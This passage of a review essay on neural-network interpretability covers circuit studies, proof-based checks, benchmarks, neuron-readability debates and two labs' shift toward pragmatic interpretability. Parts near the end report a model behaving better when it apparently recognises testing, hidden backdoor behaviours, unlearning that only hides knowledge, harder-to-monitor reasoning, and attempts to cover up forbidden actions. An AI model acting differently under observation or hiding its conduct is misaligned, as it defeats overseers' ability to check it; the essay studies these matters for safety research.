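| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and some stopped only one game | Transistors help with general operations such as addition, not with particular games |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors tracked brightness closely | The five examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
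| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past helps to predict another's activity | Some correct links, some false ones and some missing | Influence runs both ways between regions where the test found only one direction |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Some patterns followed the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

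Most of these results are true, but none of the methods led to the idea of an instruction or an adder. The methods described single transistors or whole regions, whereas the explanation lies in circuits of intermediate size. The games also used many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one sum. They add that the right hypothesis would have been fairly easy to test if anyone could have thought of it.

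"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" set a harsh test in one respect, because it didn't use programs written for the experiment. Interpretability researchers can choose a network's inputs, which makes it easier to isolate a function. But they also remove components and label neurons by what activates them, so they can make the same mistakes as the microprocessor study. A neuron whose removal stops a model from speaking French may do a general job that French happens to need, just as the supposed "Donkey Kong transistors" did a general job that the game needed.

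### Laika

A system called Laika had more success with raw computer memory. It recovered how programs organise their data, using a single snapshot of memory and no labelled examples (Cozzie, Stratton and colleagues, *Digging For Data Structures*, 2008).

Laika sorts each word of memory, a chunk of four or eight bytes, into one of four kinds: a pointer (the address of another place in memory), a zero, text or other data. It treats each address a pointer leads to as the likely start of an object, then groups objects with similar patterns. In an example from Cozzie and colleagues, three objects have the patterns 0AAD, AAAD and A0AD, where A is a pointer and D is other data. Laika puts them in one class, although their bytes are quite different. The objects form a list in which each item points to the item before it, the item after it and a piece of text. The zeros appear where the first item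 has nothing before it and the last has nothing after it.

To choose between possible groupings, Laika uses Bayes's rule:

P(classes, objects | memory) ∝ P(memory | classes, objects) × P(objects | classes) × P(classes).

The first factor on the right is high when the classes fit the memory well. The second is zero if any objects overlap and one otherwise. The third gets smaller with every extra class, which stops Laika from giving each object its own class. There are too many groupings to try them all, so Laika searches for a good one by moving objects between classes.

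On average across seven programs, two objects that Laika grouped together were of the same real type 68 per cent of the time, and two objects of the same real type ended up in the same group 65 per cent of the time. These figures were 87 and 100 per cent for the smallest program, with 215 objects, but 52 and 49 per cent for the largest, with about 21,000. Despite these errors, Cozzie and colleagues used Laika to detect three kinds of malicious software by their data structures, and it classified all of the few dozen test samples correctly.

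Laika relies on assumptions about how people write programs. It assumes that a program's data consists of many copies of a few templates, that each template has a fixed size, and that pointers mostly lead to the start of an object. These assumptions were largely right. About 80 per cent of pointers led to the start of an object, and fewer than 1 per cent were stored where Laika would miss them. Laika did worse where programs departed from these assumptions, as in some graphical programs whose structures varied in length.

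Laika had far less data than Jonas and Kording but relied on better assumptions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since finding repeated layouts in memory is easier than explaining a processor. Laika also doesn't identify what the objects are for. Someone looking at its diagram of a program can recognize a linked list by its loop, but only if they know what a linked list is. For neural networks, the closest equivalent to Laika's assumptions is the idea that features are directions and seldom active, which is much less certain than the rules of programming.

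### Addition on a circle

The best-known success on a trained network involves modular addition, or clock addition. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 50 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right, a delayed improvement called grokking.

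According to Nanda and colleagues, the network then adds two numbers a and b in four steps.

1. It places each number on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. It combines the two points to find the angle of the sum, using the identities
 cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
 sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
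3. For every possible answer c, it computes a score,
 cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc,
 which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this at five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores.

The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates the right answer from the highest-scoring wrong answers. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. But it scores much lower at frequencies 35 and 52, and if all five frequencies count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

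Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. The input weights contained strong waves at only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The activations of 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When the researchers replaced these activations with the formulas' values, the network's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 3 per cent. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network's performance much worse, while deleting everything except those five frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

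They also used their reading to investigate why the network improved so suddenly. They measured how well earlier versions of the network did with only the five frequencies, and found that the circular method had started to form thousands of passes before the network's answers to new pairs improved. The sudden jump came when training removed what was left of the memorised answers.

### Clock or Pizza

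These checks give strong evidence for the circles and the frequencies, but researchers still disagree about the second step. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues called the method above the Clock and reported that some networks use a different one, the Pizza. These networks have fixed attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Fixed attention makes it harder to multiply the sines and cosines, so the networks take the midpoint of the two numbers on the circle instead.

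An ordinary clock face shows how this works. The pairs 11 and 1, 10 and 2, and 9 and 3 all add up to 12, and their midpoints all lie on the vertical line through 12. Other totals give other lines, so a network can work out the total from the line the midpoint is on. The trouble is that the midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre of the clock, where all the lines meet. The Pizza's score for an answer c is therefore

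|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is about 0.87 for 11 and 1, 0.5 for 10 and 2, and 0 for 9 and 3. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers opposite each other on one circle needn't be opposite on another. A network of this kind got 32.8 per cent of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with one circle, and 91.4 per cent when they left it with three.

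If a network uses the Pizza rather than the Clock, its confidence should depend on the difference between the two numbers. The confidence of the network with fixed attention did depend on this difference. When each circle was isolated, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the output scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. A researcher who had considered only the Clock might have thought 75 per cent was enough to accept it.

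Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' Clock network and found the same disc of midpoints in its first layer of neurons as in the Pizza network. After comparing hundreds of networks, they concluded that both designs use the same method and that the Clock doesn't occur naturally. An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), had argued for a single shared algorithm.

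Measuring outputs seems unlikely to settle the dispute. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the trained networks' confidence hardly depended on the difference between the two numbers, as the Clock predicts. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks which receive the numbers side by side also lack this dependence, although they don't use the Clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* also gives a reason to distrust a good fit on its own, because each method's formulas explained 81 per cent of the variation in artificial outputs generated by the other.

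Work on small networks has helped researchers recognise similar structures in larger ones. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a study by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same mechanism for decimal addition to handle months, weekdays and hours, built from circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

### Two accounts of shuffling

A similar disagreement arose over a harder task, combining permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, and five objects have 120 of them. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the task: the network receives two permutations and must predict the single permutation that has the same effect as doing both. The 120 permutations form what mathematicians call a group, and combining two of them is called group multiplication.

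Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda gave the first account in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They proposed that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, a square table of numbers, multiplies two matrices to combine their permutations, and compares the product with each possible answer. Later that year, Dashiell Stander and colleagues offered a different account in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They noticed that single neurons respond to sets of permutations called cosets, such as all those that move the object in place 2 to place 5.

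Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams were right about single neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. A version with three places makes their explanation easier to follow. Suppose permutation y swaps places 1 and 2, and permutation x then swaps places 2 and 3. The network has a neuron for every pair of a starting place and a finishing place, and it gives each place a height, say 1, 0 and −1. Each neuron computes

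The formula is ReLU(a − b), where a is the height of the place from which x moves an object to the finish, and b is the height of the place to which y moves it from the start.

Permutation y moves the object from place 1 to place 2, and x moves an object in place 2 to place 3. The neuron for start 1 and finish 3 therefore has both heights equal to 0 and outputs 0. To finish in place 1, the object would have to be in place 1 when x is applied, but y has moved it to place 2. The neuron for start 1 and finish 1 therefore outputs 1 − 0 = 1, which lowers the scores of all answers that leave the object in place 1, relative to the other answers.

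The neurons that match the right answer always output 0, so none of them lowers its score. For a wrong answer, at least one of its three neurons always lowers its score. The differences in height for those three neurons add up to zero, because each height appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The differences can't all be zero, because then the answer would be right, so at least one of them is positive.

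With five objects, the heights come from five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, measured along one direction. With four objects, the points form a tetrahedron, which Wu and colleagues could plot directly from a network's weights. Their account explains what both earlier teams saw, because the matrices of the first account move these points around, and the permutations that take a given start to a given finish form a coset.

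### Testing explanations by proof

Wu and colleagues wanted to test their explanation more strictly than by judging whether it seemed plausible, so they turned explanations into proofs about accuracy. They wrote programs that take a network's weights and an explanation of them, and return a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false.

Trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives the network's exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. A good explanation should make checking the accuracy quicker. The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the right answer's lead over the alternatives. It then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 points and the differences can't reduce that lead by more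 than 3, the real network must be right too. If they could reduce it by 6, the program can't guarantee that the real network is right. According to Wu and colleagues, the idealised network treats every pair alike, so a single run is enough to find its lead.

Wu and colleagues tested 100 networks that they had trained on the permutations of five objects. The coset explanation guaranteed 0 per cent accuracy for all of them. The matrix explanation gave no useful guarantee either, because it didn't explain what the ReLUs do. Wu and colleagues' own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, and its proofs took about a third as long as trying every pair. For roughly half the networks, it guaranteed nothing. When they looked more closely at the networks where the proofs had failed, they found that many did depart from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons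 for some pairs of places, and nobody yet understood how these networks worked.

Interventions were less decisive. Stander and colleagues changed parts of their networks and found effects consistent with the coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which that account could not be true, and found similar effects. A successful intervention is weak support for an explanation if a rival explanation predicts the same effect.

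A tight guarantee is much stronger support for an explanation, because it covers every input and accounts for all the differences between the explanation and the network. A poor guarantee is weaker evidence against an explanation, because someone might find a better way to turn the explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues' account also explains why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix far more often than another of the same size, which the matrix account had left unexplained. The common kind needs only 5 points and so 25 neurons, while the rarer kind needs 10 points and 100 neurons.

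Together, these results are a good reason to prefer the proposed explanation, but they don't prove that it is the only correct one. Two equivalent descriptions of a network, such as the counter and the shifter, could support the same guarantee. The method also needs a right answer for every input, which is easy to define for permutations but not for most of what a language model does.

### Benchmarks with known answers

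Researchers have since built collections of networks and data for testing methods in this way. One, InterpBench, contains small transformers with known circuits. Its makers turn a short program into a transformer, then train another transformer whose parts do the same jobs but whose weights look like those of an ordinary network. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds labels for 163 components in 84 of these circuits, to test whether AI agents can work out what each component does.

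Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used InterpBench and several language models to test a standard score for circuits. To calculate it, researchers keep a circuit, replace the signals from the rest of the network and measure how much the output changes. Geng and colleagues checked which of two circuits of equal size better reproduced the network's answers to new inputs. When the replacement signals came from other inputs, the worse circuit scored better in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of the InterpBench pairs, depending on the task. When the replacements were zeros, the share reached 70 per cent on two tasks.

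This is probably because replacing signals also changes what the circuit itself receives, so a circuit can score well because it works with the replacements. Geng and colleagues reversed 96 of 100 selected errors by restoring some of the original signals. Their own check also replaces signals, so it isn't a perfect measure, but the known circuits all scored above 97 per cent on it.

The results for sparse autoencoders are worse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each autoencoder had the right number of entries and was set to use the right number at a time. Three designs accounted for 67 to 73 per cent of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the true directions. A fourth recovered nearly all of them when every feature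 was equally common. The space is very crowded, so real networks may be easier, but the result shows that an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a similar gap on larger and more realistic artificial data, in which some features are related. One design improved its reconstructions by using the overlap between directions, without learning the true features.

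We can know exactly what a network was trained to do without knowing how it does it. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Nobody understands most of these networks, and the largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

### What the readers already knew

In all of these successes, people had the concepts they needed before they started. Cozzie and colleagues knew about pointers, and the makers of artificial benchmarks choose the features themselves. Modular addition is a better test in this respect, because nobody put the circles into the network, but Nanda and colleagues could still draw on Fourier analysis.

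Modular multiplication shows how much this matters. Networks learn it too, but when researchers looked for waves in their weights, they found nearly every frequency instead of a handful. This suggested a different and less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the researchers had been using the wrong kind of wave. The network turns multiplication into addition by using exponents, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

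| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding their exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and looking up the number with exponent 5. That number is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Once the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remained, and they could read the network much as they would read one that adds.

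People had changed only the mathematics they applied to the network's weights. If nobody had thought of these exponents, the network would still have looked unreadable, and no score or proof would have supplied the idea. A test of whether people can read truly alien content would need readers who lack the concept, as Green lacked the hash table. Tests on language models with planted secrets come closer, but their readers lack only a fact and already have the concepts needed to understand it.

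## Reading the weights of trained networks

Researchers could read the networks that add and multiply partly because those networks are small. In large models, most research has studied activations instead of weights. An activation comes with the text that produced it, so a researcher can collect the texts that produce the highest values and look for something they share. A weight, by contrast, is a multiplier whose effect depends on the numbers that reach it and on what later layers do with the result.

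But the weights are the same for every input, including inputs nobody has tried. Suppose a neuron computes

ReLU(a + b − 1),

where a is 1 if a text contains a certain password, b is 1 if it asks for a confidential file, and both are otherwise 0. The neuron outputs 1 only for a text that does both. If no test text does, the activation is always 0 and the neuron looks useless, while its weights show exactly when it would become active. To see this, though, a reader must first work out what a and b stand for, which depends on the layers before. The neuron also matters only if later layers use its output.

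### Circuits and vocabulary projections

In *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues read the weights of the image classifier InceptionV1. One of its neurons detects cars. Its weights connect it to neurons in the previous layer that detect windows and wheels, and they favour windows near the top of the neuron's field of view and wheels near the bottom. Anyone who knows what the earlier neurons detect can see from these weights how the network recognises a car. In the next layer, however, the network seemed to spread car detection across neurons that mainly detected dogs, which became a famous example of superposition.

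In language models, researchers can compare a neuron's output weights with the vocabulary. These weights form a fixed vector v, which the neuron multiplies by its activation and adds to the residual stream. The model later scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the stream with that token's direction, u. If v · u is 2 for "Paris" and 0.1 for "spoon", an activation of 3 directly raises the score of "Paris" by 6 and that of "spoon" by 0.3. In 2022 Mor Geva and colleagues found that many of these vectors most strongly raise the scores of tokens that share a recognisable theme. The calculation leaves out any effect v has through later layers.

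What a neuron adds can explain behaviour that seems arbitrary from its inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", but an automated description of when it is active doesn't mention the name.

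In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes the simple projection more trustworthy. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

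Like any label in existing words, the list of highest-scoring tokens could look reasonable even if the vector represented a concept with no name.

### Splitting the weights into components

A list of features also leaves out the computation that connects them. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview with Lee Sharkey of the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of some networks that arrange the days of the week in a plane. Such a network can find the next day by rotating the plane a seventh of a turn. If a sparse autoencoder lists the days as seven separate features, the list doesn't show that one rotation links them.

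Studying a circuit also means inserting autoencoders in several layers. Bushnaq (2024) points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that this could add to the information they lose.

Parameter decomposition splits up the weights themselves. It treats all the weights in a network as one long list of numbers, W, and looks for components of the same length that add up to it:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

There are endless ways to do this, so the method needs further requirements. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). APD trains the components to reduce three losses:

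- The faithfulness loss is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
- The minimality loss is the difference between the original network's output and the output that the few most important components produce on their own.
- The simplicity loss penalises components that spread over more layers than necessary or have a higher rank than necessary. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes a single direction.

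For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how strongly each component affects the output. It adds up the k components with the strongest effects, runs the network again with only those, and adjusts them so that the new output comes closer to the original.

The rock, paper and scissors triangle shows what the method should find. The network's weights turn three features into two activations:

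| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First activation | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| Second activation | 0 | √3/2 | −√3/2 |

Splitting this table by rows treats each activation as a part of the network, and the network then needs both parts to process a text that mentions only paper. Splitting it by columns gives components that each have rank one and store one throw, so the network needs only one component for a text that mentions only one throw. The column split is therefore the better decomposition, even though both splits add up to the same weights. In a toy model of superposition, APD likewise found components that each matched one feature.

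A decomposition can score well on all three losses and still be wrong. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 3, and a decomposition splits the weight of 3 into 3, 5 and −5. The components add up correctly, and the first one gives the right output by itself. But the first two together multiply the input by 8, so the 5 and the −5 aren't real parts of the network and only cancel each other out.

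*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) deals with this by switching the supposedly unimportant components on and off at random during training. The output should stay the same whichever of them are on. The method also learns how important each component is for each input, so researchers don't have to choose k in advance. It recovered the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately than APD, and its results depended less on the choice of settings.

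Random tests can miss rare failures. Twenty unimportant components can be combined in more than a million ways, and perhaps only a few of those combinations change the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which searches for those combinations directly. It requires that every set containing the causally important components be sufficient to produce the output. VPD also applies the approach to a language model, whereas earlier methods worked mainly on toy models.

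This is a stricter standard than a sparse autoencoder has to meet. The method does not need a list of concepts in advance, so it could isolate a mechanism that no human has thought of, but it would not explain what the mechanism does. In the weekday example, a component might contain the rotation, but a researcher would still have to recognise that the things it rotates are days.

Decomposition also gives up part of the advantage of reading weights. The components add up to the whole network, but the training data determines how the network is divided. If two mechanisms always operate together in that data, the method is unlikely to separate them, even though an unusual input might need only one. The preference for low rank is another assumption. It suits the triangle, where each feature has one direction, but a network could have a single mechanism that no low-rank matrix captures.

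### Describing what fine-tuning changed

Explaining a change in the weights may be easier than explaining all of them. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a new task or gives it new facts, and researchers can subtract the old weights from the new ones. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), Avichal Goel and colleagues trained a verbalizer to put such differences into words, a method they called diff interpretation tuning.

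They first fine-tuned many copies of a model, each in a way they could label. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, to work with all the copies. If W is the original model, D one of the changes and A the adapter, a model with the weights

W + D + A

should answer a question about its own training with a correct description of D. Training adjusts only A. To examine a new fine-tuned model, researchers add the same adapter and ask the same question.

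Goel and colleagues tested the method on hidden behaviours and newly learned facts, and reported accurate descriptions in both settings. In principle, the method could reveal a behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase, even if the investigator never discovers the phrase. But these were proofs of concept, and the changes tested were similar to those the adapter had been trained on. An adapter that has seen only some kinds of change may give a fluent but false answer about another kind, and the error would be especially hard to notice if the content were alien.

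Comparing individual neurons provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model's description of itself. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with its counterpart in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and fine-tuning appeared to reuse functions that the neurons already had. They also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which someone testing only the model's answers could easily miss.

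Both approaches need an earlier model for comparison. They can help explain what fine-tuning added, but not what the model had learned before, which is most of what a tool for reading weights would need to explain.

### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He thinks that he and others misread the classic examples of superposition, and that a network's own neurons and circuits are mostly readable without a second network to untangle them.

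One of the best-known examples was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes that it detects a V shape common to both. A car feature also seemed to spread into dog neurons. He and Olah had thought that the network stored it there for later neurons to recover, but he found that no later neuron uses that combination. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of the right shape.

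Cammarata's main evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, which he attributes to faults in the architecture and to weak tools. When he trained versions with architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then varied the network's size 300-fold. The smaller versions used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger versions divided among several neurons. Superposition would instead predict that the smaller versions pack unrelated things together.

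This is good evidence that crowding was not the main problem in InceptionV1. It is less direct evidence about language models, which cover far more subjects. In 2023 the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in an Anthropic study, and a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata has since made preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, a much larger open model. Neurons in such models can output negative as well as positive numbers, so he counts each sign separately, as a "pole". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent.

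"Interpretable" here means that someone can identify what a pole mainly does and see why its uses belong together, even if they don't look alike. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation. A chain of small steps could connect almost any two topics, so a plausible chain isn't enough to support this explanation. He says he has watched neurons develop this way during training, which is better evidence than a story invented afterwards.

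The percentage depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its other activations seemed unrelated but turned out to predict that "boat" would come next, which the labelling tool had missed because it looked only at earlier words. In small samples that he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that about 97 per cent of strong activations are not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against relying too heavily on any single score.

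### Testing the descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested some of these ideas more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. They found that most neurons had only one function or one that mattered far more than the others, although some had several unrelated functions.

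AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Using these descriptions, another model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random passages with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a passage about Colorado, for example, differs obviously from a random one. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. The guesses repaired 73 per cent of the most damage that such a replacement could repair. Agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

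These tests come close to what reading requires, because the descriptions predict new cases and the replacement affects the model's output. They work best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that weak activations matter little, since setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of them in the experts to zero increased the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. But Bushnaq warned about autoencoders that a seemingly small increase in loss can represent a large amount of training, especially in a model that already predicts well, and the same warning applies here.

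inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them.

| Model family | Sizes compared, in weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
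| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has an "expert" that every token uses, and they left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included this expert in the count, it found that Tigges and colleagues' rule kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorted the tokens.

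If 3 per cent of the neurons in the largest Gemma model were as hard to understand as the unexplained ones in Cammarata's estimate, the model would use about 8,600 of these hard neurons for every token. The two figures come from different models, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that explaining a high percentage of neurons can still leave thousands unexplained.

### How much of a network people understand

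MIT Technology Review asked other researchers about the essay, and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised their replies. Christopher Potts of Stanford University regarded it as little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

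Potts's criticism is fair if applied only to the essay, but the later experiments support the hypothesis. Hilton's and Cammarata's estimates measure different things, so both can be right. Cammarata counts neurons whose main job someone can name, while Hilton's estimate concerns how the whole network works. Engineers can explain what every transistor in a microprocessor does, but that alone doesn't tell them how the chip carries out an instruction.

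ARC's own experience suggests why Hilton's estimate is so low. After the network with 32 parameters, the next largest one its researchers put substantial effort into had 432, and they failed to understand it fully. There is no agreed unit for measuring the "workings" of a network, so 0.01 per cent is better taken as a judgement than as a measurement. It is still more relevant than the 90 per cent to anyone trying to show that a model contains no hidden optimiser.

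A label can also fail in situations that its author never saw. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out in reply to Goodfire that an early purpose of interpretability was to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second function related to tornadoes. A smaller collection of texts might not have revealed it. Labels based on observed activations therefore may not hold for untried inputs, even when they describe the network's own neurons. Covering those inputs requires tracing the weights that lead into a neuron and working out everything that could activate it.

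### Two laboratories change course

In 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the field's goal as something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal how a model works. That December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explained that it was disappointed with its own and others' progress, and that most existing techniques struggled with long chains of reasoning and with models that use tools.

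Several technical obstacles contributed to the decision. Features may be in superposition across layers as well as within them. Replacing activations with an autoencoder's output introduces errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When part of a network is removed, the rest can also compensate, so the removal doesn't cleanly show what that part did. Building models to be readable was another possible route, but such models seemed unlikely to become efficient enough for leading systems.

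The team had also seen a method succeed without a full account of the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 per cent, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team took the difference between the model's activations for a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

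Google DeepMind now wants researchers to measure progress by tasks of this kind, such as discovering a goal that someone else has hidden in a model. The post calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not claim it is impossible. The team chose a different one partly because it wants results within about ten years, with particular weight on the next two to five. Nanda was more pessimistic in an interview for the podcast *80,000 Hours*. He thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, and saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

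Anthropic described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into readable parts, and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that people can learn less from models' written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's researchers also have real incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Some of the newer methods, such as natural language autoencoders, translate activations into sentences.

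These decisions are evidence about what two experienced teams expect to work soon, and they suggest that a plan requiring a complete reading is less likely to be ready in time. They don't establish that a complete reading is unachievable, because the teams had practical as well as technical reasons for them.

Researchers using microscope AI can extract a useful regularity from a model and test it against the world without understanding most of the network. Dalrymple's suggestion of keeping only the understood part of a world-model also allows for a partial reading. But Hubinger's version of microscope AI requires people to check that the network isn't optimising for anything, and a partial reading can't rule that out. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda described the plan of completely reverse-engineering a model to be certain that it contains no deception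 as narrow. He preferred to use interpretability for tasks such as finding out why a model had done something suspicious.

The change in priorities also affects which tools researchers develop. Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simpler methods usually did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Tasks based on familiar concepts, such as deception and awareness of being tested, therefore favour probes and steering. These methods are little help in finding a concept that only the model has.

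## Translating activations into sentences

A sparse autoencoder can find a direction for a concept that only the model has, but somebody still has to describe that direction. Autoencoders often learn tens of thousands of directions, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models instead. These models at first labelled single directions and now also describe whole activations in sentences.

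### Automatic labels

Researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model and pick out the passages that most strongly activate one feature. A second language model reads those passages and writes a label for what they share. To score the label, researchers give it to a language model along with other passages. In a test called fuzzing, they mark some words in each passage, and this language model uses the label to predict whether those words activate the feature.

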